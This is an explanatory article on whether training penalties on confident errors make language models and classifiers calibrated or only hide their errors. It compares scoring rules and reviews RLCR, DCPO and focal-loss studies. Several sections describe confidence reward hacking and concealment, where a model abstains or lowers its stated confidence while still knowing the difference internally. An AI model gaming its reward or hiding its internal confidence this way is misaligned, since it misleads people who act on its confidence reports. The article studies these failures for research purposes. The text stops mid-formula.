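# Does Penalizing a Model's Confident Errors Teach Calibration or Concealment?

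## What a confident error is, and what a penalty on it might teach

A confident error is a wrong answer that a machine-learning model gives with high confidence. An image classifier makes one when it assigns 99% probability to the wrong label, and a language model makes one when it gives a false answer to a factual question and says it is 95% sure. Such errors matter because people and software use a model's confidence to decide which answers to check. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that people tend to act on wrong answers that sound sure and double-check right ones that sound hesitant.

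Developers can respond by penalizing confident errors during training, and the number of these errors then usually falls. This can happen in several ways, only some of which make the model's confidence more useful to people who rely on it.

### Three kinds of confidence

Confidence here means the probability a model assigns to an answer being correct. Researchers obtain it from three sources, and a result about confidence from one source often doesn't hold for another.

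Output probability is confidence read from the probabilities that the model computes. A classifier computes one for every possible class, and the probability of the winning class serves as its confidence. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$P(a \mid q) = P(w_1 \mid q) \times P(w_2 \mid q, w_1) \times \cdots \times P(w_n \mid q, w_1, \ldots, w_{n-1})$$

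Here q is the question, a is the answer, w₁ to wₙ are the answer's n tokens, and each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. The product shrinks as the answer gets longer, so researchers often take the n-th root before comparing answers of different lengths.

Stated confidence is the figure a language model writes in its answer, such as "80%". Internal confidence is an estimate of correctness that researchers can read from the model's activations, the intermediate numbers a network computes before its output. They read it with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict from the activations whether the answer is right. Models also signal doubt through behavior, most plainly through abstention (declining to answer, for example by writing "I don't know").

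Whether a model looks overconfident can depend on how its confidence is measured. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took answers from five open language models on four sets of questions and measured each answer's output probability, varying only the text that came before it. The average probability was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. Because the answers were the same, their accuracy was too, yet the models looked underconfident in nearly every setting with the bare question and overconfident in every setting with the original prompt.

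### Calibration and discrimination

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are correct. Calibration is a property of a collection of answers and is separate from accuracy. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a model that always reports a confidence of 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't indicate which answers are wrong.

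The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort N answers into M groups, or bins, of similar confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin B, and average the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The best possible ECE is zero. ECE measures the size of miscalibration but not its direction, because the formula takes absolute values. Ao, Rueger and Siddharthan (2023), in *Two Sides of Miscalibration*, therefore proposed a signed version, confidence minus accuracy, which is positive for an overconfident model and negative for an underconfident one. They cared about underconfidence because, when a system passes low-confidence predictions to human experts, an underconfident model sends them many correct answers that don't need checking.

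Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Its usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. Ties earn half credit, a convention that *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) spells out:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

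In this formula, c⁺ is the confidence of a right answer and c⁻ is the confidence of a wrong one. A model that gives every answer the same confidence gets an AUROC of 0.5, no better than guessing. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence values, so subtracting 0.2 from all of them leaves it unchanged but may ruin calibration.

Real models can discriminate well and still be poorly calibrated. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports strong discrimination alongside high ECE in several open language models. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares one forecasting model's stated confidence with its internal confidence, as read by a probe. The two had nearly the same AUROC, about 0.76, but ECE was 0.093 for stated confidence and 0.044 for internal confidence. Forecasts that the model gave with a stated confidence of 0.93 came true only 70% of the time.

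The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between confidence c and outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better:

$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

It is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the reported probability is the true one. Statisticians split it into parts, a method that Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, apply to language models:

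$$\mathrm{Brier} = \mathrm{reliability} - \mathrm{resolution} + \mathrm{uncertainty}$$

Reliability is a squared calibration error, so lower is better. Resolution grows as accuracy differs more between high-confidence and low-confidence answers. Uncertainty is accuracy × (1 − accuracy), so it depends only on how often the model is right.

### How a penalty acts on a model

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. Classifiers usually learn from a loss, a number that is higher when the output is worse. The training procedure calculates how the loss would change with each weight, then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In reinforcement learning, the model produces complete answers, a rule assigns each one a reward, and training makes answers with higher rewards more probable.

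Language models that reason through mathematics or factual questions often learn by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program compares the model's answer with a known solution and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) criticize this rule for rewarding a lucky guess as much as knowledge, and an abstention no more than a wrong answer. Guessing instead of abstaining can therefore raise the model's reward but never lower it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute many of the plausible falsehoods that language models produce to the same incentive in training and evaluation.

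The simplest penalty on confident errors subtracts from the reward whenever a model gives a wrong answer with high confidence. Training reinforces any change in the weights that raises the total reward. A model can reduce the penalty by learning to recognize hard questions, but it can also do so by stating lower confidence after every answer, which is plausibly easier to learn. If the penalty applies only to wrong answers, and the reward doesn't increase with confidence in right ones, a model can avoid the penalty entirely by stating 0 every time.

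### One hundred questions

Suppose a language model answers 100 questions. Sixty are easy, and it gets 90% of them right. Forty are hard, and it gets 30% of them right. In total, it gets 54 + 12 = 66 right and 34 wrong. A confident error here is a wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0.8 or above.

Before any penalty, the model gives a confidence of 0.95 after every answer. All 34 of its mistakes are therefore confident errors, and its ECE is 0.95 − 0.66 = 0.29. The table compares this untrained model with four that a penalty might produce.

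| Model | Stated confidence, easy questions | Stated confidence, hard questions | Accuracy | Confident errors | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.95 | 0.95 | 66% | 34 | 0.29 | 0.309 | 0.50 |
| (a) | 0.90 | 0.30 | 66% | 6 | 0 | 0.138 | 0.82 |
| (b) | 0.66 | 0.66 | 66% | 0 | 0 | 0.224 | 0.50 |
| (c) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 66% | 0 | 0.26 | 0.292 | 0.50 |
| (d) | 0.90 | 0, writes "unknown" | 54% | 6 | 0 | 0.054 | 0.93 |

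Some language models that haven't been trained to report calibrated confidence state high confidence in most of their answers. Damani and colleagues trained a model on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and rewarded it only for correctness. It reached 63% accuracy, with an AUROC of 0.50 and an ECE and Brier score of 0.37 each. A model with the same accuracy would get these scores if it stated complete certainty after every answer. Ghosh and colleagues asked five Qwen2.5 models for a confidence between 0 and 100, and 13,121 of 15,000 responses were 90 or higher.

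Model (a) has learned to tell easy questions from hard ones. There are 66 × 34 = 2,244 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has the higher confidence in 1,512 of these pairs, the two are tied in 660, and the wrong answer has the higher confidence in 72. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of (1,512 + 330) / 2,244 = 0.82. A person who reviews every answer with confidence below 0.8 would check 40 answers and find 28 of the 34 mistakes. The other six are confident errors, and they should remain, because a model that accurately reports 0.9 confidence is wrong on one in ten of those answers.

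Model (b) reports its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer. It has no confident errors and an ECE of zero, so it does at least as well as model (a) on those two measures. Yet its confidence is useless for choosing which answers to review. That confidence is 0.24 too low on easy questions and 0.36 too high on hard ones, and the two gaps cancel in the ECE because all the answers fall into the same bin.

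Ghosh and colleagues found a milder version of this in real data. They used 842 questions, of which the models answered 28% correctly. After a calibration step, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.033, much better than the 0.068 for agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question. But sampling agreement had twice the resolution and a better Brier score, 0.147 against 0.171, because stated confidence mostly stayed close to the average accuracy.

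In model (c), confidence has dropped too far. The model is right 66% of the time but states a confidence of 0.40, so the signed gap is −0.26, and anyone reviewing answers below 0.8 must check all 100. It still beats the untrained model on confident errors, ECE and Brier score. When a model starts out overconfident, a uniform cut in confidence often improves its measured calibration. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes this effect in a set of calibration methods that lowered confidence on all questions alike, which reduced ECE by bringing average confidence closer to accuracy.

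Model (d) has stopped attempting the hard questions. If abstentions count as wrong answers, each "unknown" at confidence 0 is a perfectly predicted failure and adds nothing to the Brier score. Model (a) accurately states 0.3 on the same questions and incurs an average penalty of 0.21 on each. Ranking by Brier score alone would therefore put model (d) first by a wide margin, and AUROC would also rank it first, although the model now gets 12 fewer questions right. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, call such behavior confidence reward hacking, meaning that a model answers wrongly or not at all, with low confidence, because this earns a higher reward than trying. They list the Brier score, used alone as a reward, among the schemes that encourage it.

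It is less clear whether model (d) is a worse model. On the hard questions it gave up 12 right answers and avoided 28 wrong ones, a trade that someone who would act on every answer might accept. Some evaluations also reward it. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a benchmark of factual recall, has a net score that credits right answers, penalizes wrong ones and does not penalize declining. If a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right one adds, model (a) would score 66 − 34 = 32 and model (d) 54 − 6 = 48. But a user can't learn from model (d) that an answer to each hard question had a 30% chance of being right, which is useful to know when answers are easy to check.

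### Three readings of the same fall

All four trained models make far fewer confident errors than the untrained one. Neither that count nor ECE distinguishes model (a) from model (d), and model (b) looks best on both. Such a drop in confident errors has three possible interpretations.

The first reading is recalibration, in which the model has learned when it is likely to be wrong, as in model (a). If so, AUROC should rise, the signed gap between confidence and accuracy should shrink toward zero, and the model should answer as many questions correctly as before.

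The second is blanket underconfidence, in which confidence drops on right and wrong answers alike, to below what accuracy warrants. Model (c) fits this description because its signed gap is negative and its AUROC has not changed. Model (b) is a borderline case. Its confidence fell just as indiscriminately, but the average now matches its accuracy, so the problem can be detected from AUROC but not from the signed gap.

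The third reading is concealment, in which the measured signal falls without a matching fall in what it was meant to measure. The term doesn't imply intent. A crude case would be a model that states 0.79 after every answer, so that none of its 34 mistakes counts as a confident error but it still makes all of them. Model (d) is a partial case, because its much better Brier score comes from answering fewer questions. Reporting accuracy and the number of abstentions alongside the confidence measures shows this.

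Another form of concealment can't be detected from the answers. Suppose a probe trained on model (c)'s activations still separates right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.82. The model would then still distinguish easy questions from hard ones internally, but its stated confidence would no longer reflect the difference. An AUROC of only 0.5 would suggest that the distinction was absent, or at least that this probe could not find it. The two cases call for different remedies, even though stated confidence is 0.40 throughout in both.

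However, probing a model only after training would reveal little about a penalty's effect, because the gap between internal and stated confidence can exist before anyone applies a penalty. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes language models of 3 to 9 billion parameters whose stated confidence is near its maximum whether they are right or wrong, while probes on the same questions reach AUROCs between 0.6 and 0.8. To attribute concealment to a penalty, researchers need to measure internal and stated confidence on the same questions before and after training. Model developers seldom publish even simpler calibration measures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration results in the public reports for nine recent model releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

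## The case that penalties teach calibration

The best argument that penalizing confident errors teaches calibration depends on also rewarding confident right answers. With only the penalty, a model can avoid it by never stating high confidence. If right answers also get more reward when the model states high confidence in them, and the penalty and reward are suitably balanced, the model gets the most reward on average by stating its true chance of being right. Lowering its stated confidence on every answer would reduce that reward. A short proof supports this argument, and researchers have tested it on several language models.

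Ordinary reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) gives a model 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Guessing therefore beats abstaining, and a guess earns the same reward whether the model states a confidence of 0.1 or 0.99. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that nothing in this reward lowers confidence in a wrong answer.

Whether ordinary training makes overconfidence worse depends on the task. In MIT EECS's article *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”*, one of the department's researchers says that such training "actively hurts" calibration. Results from Damani and colleagues, whose work the article describes, support this claim on unfamiliar tasks. After RLVR training on HotpotQA, the model's ECE on six other datasets rose from 0.40 to 0.46. On HotpotQA itself, ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.37 because accuracy rose from 40% to 63%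 while stated confidence stayed near its maximum. Even there, AUROC fell from 0.54 to 0.50.

### Why the true probability earns the most

Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. Its reward is correctness minus the squared error of that confidence:

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

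A right answer with stated confidence q scores 1 − (1 − q)², which grows with q. A wrong answer scores −q², so the penalty is 0.90 at a stated confidence of 0.95 but only 0.09 at 0.30.

Now suppose that the answer has a true chance p of being right. The average reward is:

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

Only the last term depends on q, and it is zero when q equals p. Reporting the true chance p therefore gives the highest expected score, which is what makes a scoring rule proper. Any other report lowers the expected score by the square of its distance from p. On a question with p = 0.3, stating 0.3 scores 0.09 on average, stating 0 scores 0, and stating 0.95 scores −0.33.

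With the best report, the average reward is p². This rises with p, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 earns 0, less than any genuine attempt earns on average with a calibrated confidence.

Averaged over a set of questions, this reward equals accuracy minus the Brier score. In the hundred-question example, model (a), which states 0.90 on easy questions and 0.30 on hard ones, receives the highest reward, 0.52. Model (d), which refuses the hard questions, receives 0.49, although it had the best Brier score. Model (b), which states 0.66 after every answer, receives 0.44. A model that states 0.40 throughout receives 0.37, and the overconfident untrained model receives 0.35. The reward thus favors recalibration over the alternatives. But going from the untrained model to (b) gives about half of the available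 improvement, and a model can make that change without learning anything about which questions are hard.

Other proper scoring rules also make the true chance the best report, but not all of them preserve the incentive to answer well. Damani and colleagues consider rewards of the form λy − S(q, y), where S is a proper penalty and λ is the bonus for a right answer. Higher accuracy always pays if and only if:

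$$S(p,1) - S(p,0) \le \lambda \quad \text{for every } p$$

For the squared error, the left side is 1 − 2p, which never exceeds 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough. The logarithmic rule penalizes a right answer by −log q and a wrong one by −log(1 − q). Its left side is log((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches 0, so no finite bonus is enough. With a bonus of 1, a calibrated attempt at p = 0.3 loses 0.31 on average, while an answer that is sure to be wrong, given with a stated confidence of 0, loses nothing. In a toy prediction task, a model trained on this reward stopped giving valid answers, though the same reward did not cause this on HotpotQA.

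### What RLCR achieved

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The model had to reason, answer, analyze what might be wrong, and then state its confidence. Damani and colleagues trained one version on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires two particular paragraphs to answer. They removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that the model would often have good reason for doubt. They trained another version on 15,000 math problems with numerical answers. The table compares both versions with models trained on correctness alone.

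| Training data | Test data | Accuracy, RLVR → RLCR | ECE, RLVR → RLCR | AUROC, RLVR → RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% → 62.1% | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.50 → 0.69 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.9% → 56.2% | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.50 → 0.68 |
| Math | Three math datasets | 72.9% → 72.7% | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.47 → 0.67 |
| Math | Five other datasets | 52.5% → 50.9% | 0.49 → 0.25 | 0.52 → 0.60 |

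An MIT EECS article says the method reduced calibration error by "up to 90 percent". It gives no figures for this, but the first row fits, with a fall from 0.37 to 0.03, or 92%. The other three rows show reductions of 49% to 62%. Damani and colleagues also claim "no loss in accuracy", which is fair for the two tests in the training domain, where the differences are under one point, but the math-trained model lost 1.6 points on other subjects.

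The rise in AUROC is better evidence of learning than the fall in ECE, because lowering confidence uniformly can't raise AUROC. On held-out HotpotQA questions with paragraphs missing, RLCR reached an AUROC of 0.80, against 0.50 for RLVR. The reward also mattered more than the instruction to think about uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues asked the RLVR model for the same written analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE rose to 0.09, still far below both RLVR figures.

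Results on individual datasets are more mixed. On CommonsenseQA, which has fairly easy multiple-choice questions, the HotpotQA-trained RLCR model was right 91% of the time but had an ECE of 0.30. Overconfidence can account for at most 0.09 of that, because confidence cannot exceed 100%, so the model was mostly underconfident. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, it was right only 12% of the time and had an ECE of 0.34. Underconfidence can account for at most 0.12 of that, because confidence cannot fall below zero, so the model was mostly overconfident. Its stated confidence changed too little between the easy test and the hard one, which is a mild version of what model (b) does. This problem does not show up in an average over datasets.

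The size of the improvement also varies with the model. With the same HotpotQA training, RLCR reduced ECE from 0.38 to 0.09 in OLMo-2-7B but only from 0.36 to 0.23 in the newer Qwen3-8B. Discrimination improved slightly in both, with AUROC rising from 0.51 to 0.58 in OLMo-2-7B and from 0.53 to 0.58 in Qwen3-8B.

### Training the confidence alone

The logarithmic rule is safe if the model can't change its answer to improve its score. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, rely on this. Their reward is log q for a right answer and log(1 − q) for a wrong one, with no bonus for correctness. The average reward and the condition for its maximum are:

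$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p\log q + (1-p)\log(1-q), \qquad \frac{p}{q} = \frac{1-p}{1-q}$$

The condition holds only at q = p, so this rule is proper too. It penalizes extreme mistakes much more than squared error does, because log(1 − q) falls without limit as q approaches 1. The researchers therefore keep q slightly above 0 and slightly below 1.

The model first answers the question, and the researchers add that answer to the input as fixed text. The model then writes a confidence from 0 to 10, and the researchers apply the reward only to those tokens, so the model can't learn to raise its reward by answering wrongly on purpose.

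Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, lowered its ECE from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised its AUROC from 0.59 to 0.86, while accuracy stayed at 63.1%. The reduction in ECE is as large as RLCR's best, and the rise in AUROC is larger. On medical exam questions that the model hadn't trained on, ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115 and AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66. On CommonsenseQA, ECE didn't improve (0.282 before, 0.293 after), although AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.64.

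Training confidence separately doesn't always work this well. Damani and colleagues tried a similar approach. They started from their RLVR model and used the squared-error penalty to train only the analysis and the stated confidence. On HotpotQA this gave an ECE of 0.08 but an AUROC of only 0.53. The model had learned roughly how often it was right, but its confidence barely distinguished its correct answers from its incorrect ones. The two experiments differ in model, data and scoring rule, so it's unclear which of these explains the different results.

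### Whether calibration costs accuracy

RLCR trains answers and confidence with a single reward, and the main objection to it is that the two goals interfere. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two goals change the model's weights in opposite directions. The paper's proof treats confidence on a question as an average over all the responses the model might give. It assumes that the model is overconfident and that its right responses tend to be more confident than its wrong ones.

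Under these assumptions, training for accuracy makes the right responses more probable. Those are also the more confident ones, so average confidence rises further. Training for calibration has to bring average confidence down, which it can do by making confident responses less probable, including many right ones. Ma and colleagues express the conflict through gradients, the directions in which the weights would have to move to improve each goal:

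$$\langle \nabla J_{\mathrm{acc}}, \nabla J_{\mathrm{cal}} \rangle = -\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\mathrm{Cov}(R, \phi) < 0$$

The left side measures how well the two directions agree and is negative when they oppose each other. On the right, ℓ is the calibration loss, c is average confidence, R is the correctness of a response, and φ is its confidence. The first factor is positive for an overconfident model, and the covariance is positive by assumption.

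The proof is incomplete because the calibration loss compares confidence with accuracy, but the derivation lets only confidence change. Raising accuracy also narrows the difference between them. With a squared loss, including that effect replaces Cov(R, φ) with Cov(R, φ) − Var(R), which can't be positive when confidence lies between 0 and 1, so the two directions no longer oppose each other. The published result holds when training treats accuracy as a fixed target, but not in general.

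RLCR also differs in scoring each response against its own outcome. At a given stated confidence q, the reward for a right answer is 2q higher than for a wrong one, whereas under RLVR the difference is always 1. The calibration term therefore strengthens the incentive to be right when q is above 0.5 and weakens it when q is below 0.5. If RLCR reduces accuracy, the loss should appear mainly on hard questions, where a calibrated model states low confidence.

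Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR and with GRPO, a standard method that samples several responses to each question and makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The GRPO version scored responses on correctness alone. Both models had to state a confidence when tested. On AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, the RLCR model was less accurate than the GRPO model on both the 2024 problems (32.8% against 40.0%) and the 2025 problems (24.1% against 28.3%), but it was 1.6 to 3 points more accurate on the three easier tests. Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so the larger loss amounts to about two problems.

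Their remedy, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), gives each part of a response its own reward. The reasoning and answer get the usual reward of 1 or 0. The confidence tokens get a reward that falls as the stated confidence moves away from a target. The target is the average of that response's correctness and the share of right answers among eight responses to the same question. Each reward changes the probability of only its own tokens, although both act on the same weights. DCPO averaged 60.8% accuracy over the five tests, compared with 56.5% for RLCR and 57.4% for GRPO. Its ECE was 0.128, compared with 0.139 for RLCR and 0.372 for GRPO. When the researchers removed the separation and kept the rest of the method, accuracy fell to 57.3% and ECE rose to 0.258.

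Part of that accuracy advantage comes from what DCPO was compared with. GRPO reached 60.4% when it didn't have to state a confidence, so DCPO mostly avoided a loss that asking for a confidence had caused. DCPO's confidence reward also isn't a proper scoring rule, because it uses absolute distance from the target. If a model has a 70% chance of being right and can't tell its good responses from its bad ones, its target is about 0.85 when it is right and 0.35 when it is wrong. Reporting 0.85, the more common target, gives the smallest average distance, so the reward favors overconfidence.

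Two later studies repeated the comparison with the same model and mathematical training data but different tests. One is by Fan and colleagues, who ran each method three times. The other is *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026). The table gives accuracy and the ECE of stated confidence, averaged over each study's mathematical tests.

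| Study | Correctness reward only | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 57.4%, ECE 0.372 | 56.5%, ECE 0.139 | 60.8%, ECE 0.128 |
| Wang and colleagues | 64.2%, ECE 0.315 | 65.3%, ECE 0.145 | 64.7%, ECE 0.122 |
| Fan and colleagues | 70.6%, ECE 0.199 | 68.2%, ECE 0.159 | 72.2%, ECE 0.217 |

RLCR lost accuracy in two of the studies and gained some in the third. Fan and colleagues also found a loss of 2.8 points on programming tasks. RLCR probably lowers accuracy by zero to three points on average, and possibly by more on the hardest problems. DCPO matched or exceeded the correctness-only reward's accuracy in every row, so separate rewards seem to protect accuracy. But they don't reliably improve calibration, since in the last row DCPO's ECE is higher than RLCR's and no better than ordinary training's.

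### Why training stops short of the best report

The proof for RLCR shows which stated confidence earns the most reward, but training may never reach it, because reinforcement learning can only reward confidence values that the model writes. Wang and colleagues sampled responses from three open models before any calibration training, and fewer than 5% had a stated confidence below 0.5. They proved that the training pressure on each value is proportional to how often the model already states it. If a model almost never writes 0.3, training barely moves it toward 0.3, even on questions where that would be the best value to report.

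Their RLCR model behaved as this predicts. During training, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise, because its stated confidence shifted between a few high values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on MinervaMath, a hard test, than on the easier MATH-500, but its average stated confidence was only 9.7% lower. The finished model had still learned something about its own mistakes, since its AUROC across eight mathematical tests was 0.82, compared with 0.73 for training on correctness alone.

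How much a penalty improves calibration depends partly on whether the model already uses the whole confidence scale. Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on its own responses, replacing the stated confidence in each with a target based on how often the model had solved that question and whether that response was right. They balanced the examples so that every target value appeared equally often. After RLCR training, ECE on the mathematical tests was 0.086 with this extra step and 0.145 without it, and AUROC was 0.86 with it and 0.82 without.

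Fan and colleagues' method, CREDO, measures a model's confidence by the relative probability of two reserved tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, instead of having the model write a number. This is a kind of output probability, so training can adjust it directly, without waiting for the model to sample a particular number. They also report the error rate among the half of the answers with the highest confidence, which is close to what a user would care about. On mathematics it was 7.3% after ordinary training, 4.8% after RLCR and 1.4% after CREDO. RLCR made more mistakes overall than ordinary training, but fewer among its most confident answers. On programming tasks, RLCR's advantage over ordinary training was too small to distinguish from random variation between runs.

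### Gaps in the measurements

None of these studies counts errors above a fixed confidence threshold before and after training, so they don't directly show how much confident errors fell. Ma and colleagues come closest, with a version of ECE that includes only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. It was 0.363 under GRPO, 0.128 under RLCR and 0.126 under DCPO.

The studies also don't compare internal confidence before and after calibration training. For comparison, Bani-Harouni and colleagues trained a probe on TriviaQA that separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.82. Much of the information that their method taught the model to state was therefore already in its activations. Without a second probe on the trained model, it is unclear whether the reward also improved that internal estimate.

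All the models had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and nearly all the tasks had answers that a program could check, such as a number, a name or a piece of code. The proof requires a reliable value of y for every response. For a long report or a piece of advice, where some claims are right and others wrong, a developer would first have to decide what the stated confidence refers to.

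## The case that penalties lower confidence across the board: evidence from classifiers

Most image classifiers are already trained with a proper scoring rule, the logarithmic rule, usually called cross-entropy. This loss is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. But a large network can memorize the labels of its training images, and its confidence on new images is often too high. Researchers have responded by adding penalties on confidence, most of which lower it for right answers as well as wrong ones.

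### Penalties that don't depend on correctness

Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, penalized confidence through entropy. The entropy H of an output is highest when a model gives every class the same probability, and zero when it gives one class all of it. They subtracted it from the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log p_y - \beta H(p), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{k} p_k \log p_k$$

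Here p_y is the output probability of the correct class y, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The entropy term doesn't contain y, so a model that gives 99% to one class incurs the same penalty whether that class is right or wrong.

How far this lowers confidence depends heavily on β. Consider a training image with one certain label and ten possible classes. Cross-entropy alone is lowest when the correct class gets a probability of 1. With the penalty, the loss is lowest where

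$$p_y \log\frac{9\,p_y}{1-p_y} = \frac{1}{\beta}$$

For β = 0.1, the loss is lowest at a confidence of 0.9996, so the penalty barely matters. For β = 1, it is lowest at 0.48. Pereyra and colleagues found that β = 1 worked best on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where their network misclassified 1.17% of the test images. A network that minimized this loss would be right about 99% of the time with a confidence of about one half.

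Label smoothing is a slightly older method that changes the labels instead. With K classes and a smoothing factor ε, it changes the target for the correct class from 1 to 1 − ε + ε/K, and the target for each of the others from 0 to ε/K. With ten classes and ε = 0.1, the new targets are 0.91 and 0.01. Because cross-entropy is proper, the best output now matches the smoothed targets. If a class has a true probability η, its best output probability is (1 − ε)η + ε/K, so in this example 0.9 becomes 0.82 and nothing exceeds 0.91. A model that gave these outputs would have no errors with confidence above 0.95, however many mistakes it made.

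The two methods are closely related. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) gives label smoothing, up to constants, as cross-entropy plus a second term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LS}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} + \frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(u \,\|\, p)$$

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another, and u is the uniform distribution. Pereyra and colleagues pointed out that reversing the order of u and p in the divergence gives the entropy penalty. The added term again doesn't contain the correct class. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) similarly shows that smoothing pushes a language model's logits, the scores that it converts into probabilities, toward equality.

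Pereyra and colleagues aimed to improve accuracy, and their gains were modest. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, label smoothing reduced test error from 7.04% to 6.89%, and the entropy penalty reduced it to 6.77%. Their paper did not report calibration, but later researchers measured it for both methods.

### What focal loss changes

Focal loss multiplies cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the correct class becomes more probable:

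$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{focal}} = -(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p$$

Focal loss multiplies cross-entropy by a factor of (1 − p)^γ, where p is the output probability of the correct class. With γ = 0, the factor is 1 and the loss is ordinary cross-entropy. With γ = 2, the factor is 0.01 for an example at p = 0.9, which cuts its loss from 0.105 to 0.001. For an example at p = 0.1, the factor is 0.81, and the loss falls only from 2.30 to 1.87. The loss on the badly classified example is 22 times the loss on the well-classified one under cross-entropy, and about 1,800 times under focal loss. Focal loss therefore increases the penalty on errors only relative to the loss on well-classified examples. In absolute terms, it mostly removes the benefit of becoming more confident in an answer that is already right.

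Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017), in *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, designed focal loss for a different problem. Some detectors find objects by classifying a dense grid of candidate locations in an image, nearly all of which contain only background. Each of these easy cases has a small loss, but there are so many that together they dominate training. Trained with focal loss, the paper's detector, RetinaNet, matched the speed of earlier detectors of this type and was more accurate than all existing detectors.

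Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, proposed using focal loss for calibration after studying how cross-entropy produces overconfidence. They trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 for 350 passes through the data. After pass 150, when they reduced the training step size, the average loss on test images began to rise, entirely because of images the network misclassified. Its output distributions became more peaked whether it was right or wrong, so it grew more confident in its mistakes.

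Their explanation is that cross-entropy reaches zero only at p = 1, so training continues to raise p after the network has classified a training image correctly. The network can do this by enlarging its weights, which magnifies the logits and makes its predictions more confident on every image, including those it gets wrong. Stopping training early limited the miscalibration, but choosing the stopping point by ECE considerably increased classification errors.

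Focal loss weakens the pressure to enlarge the weights. For the network's last layer, Mukhoti and colleagues showed that the focal gradient equals the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

$$g(p,\gamma) = (1-p)^{\gamma} - \gamma\, p\,(1-p)^{\gamma-1}\log p$$

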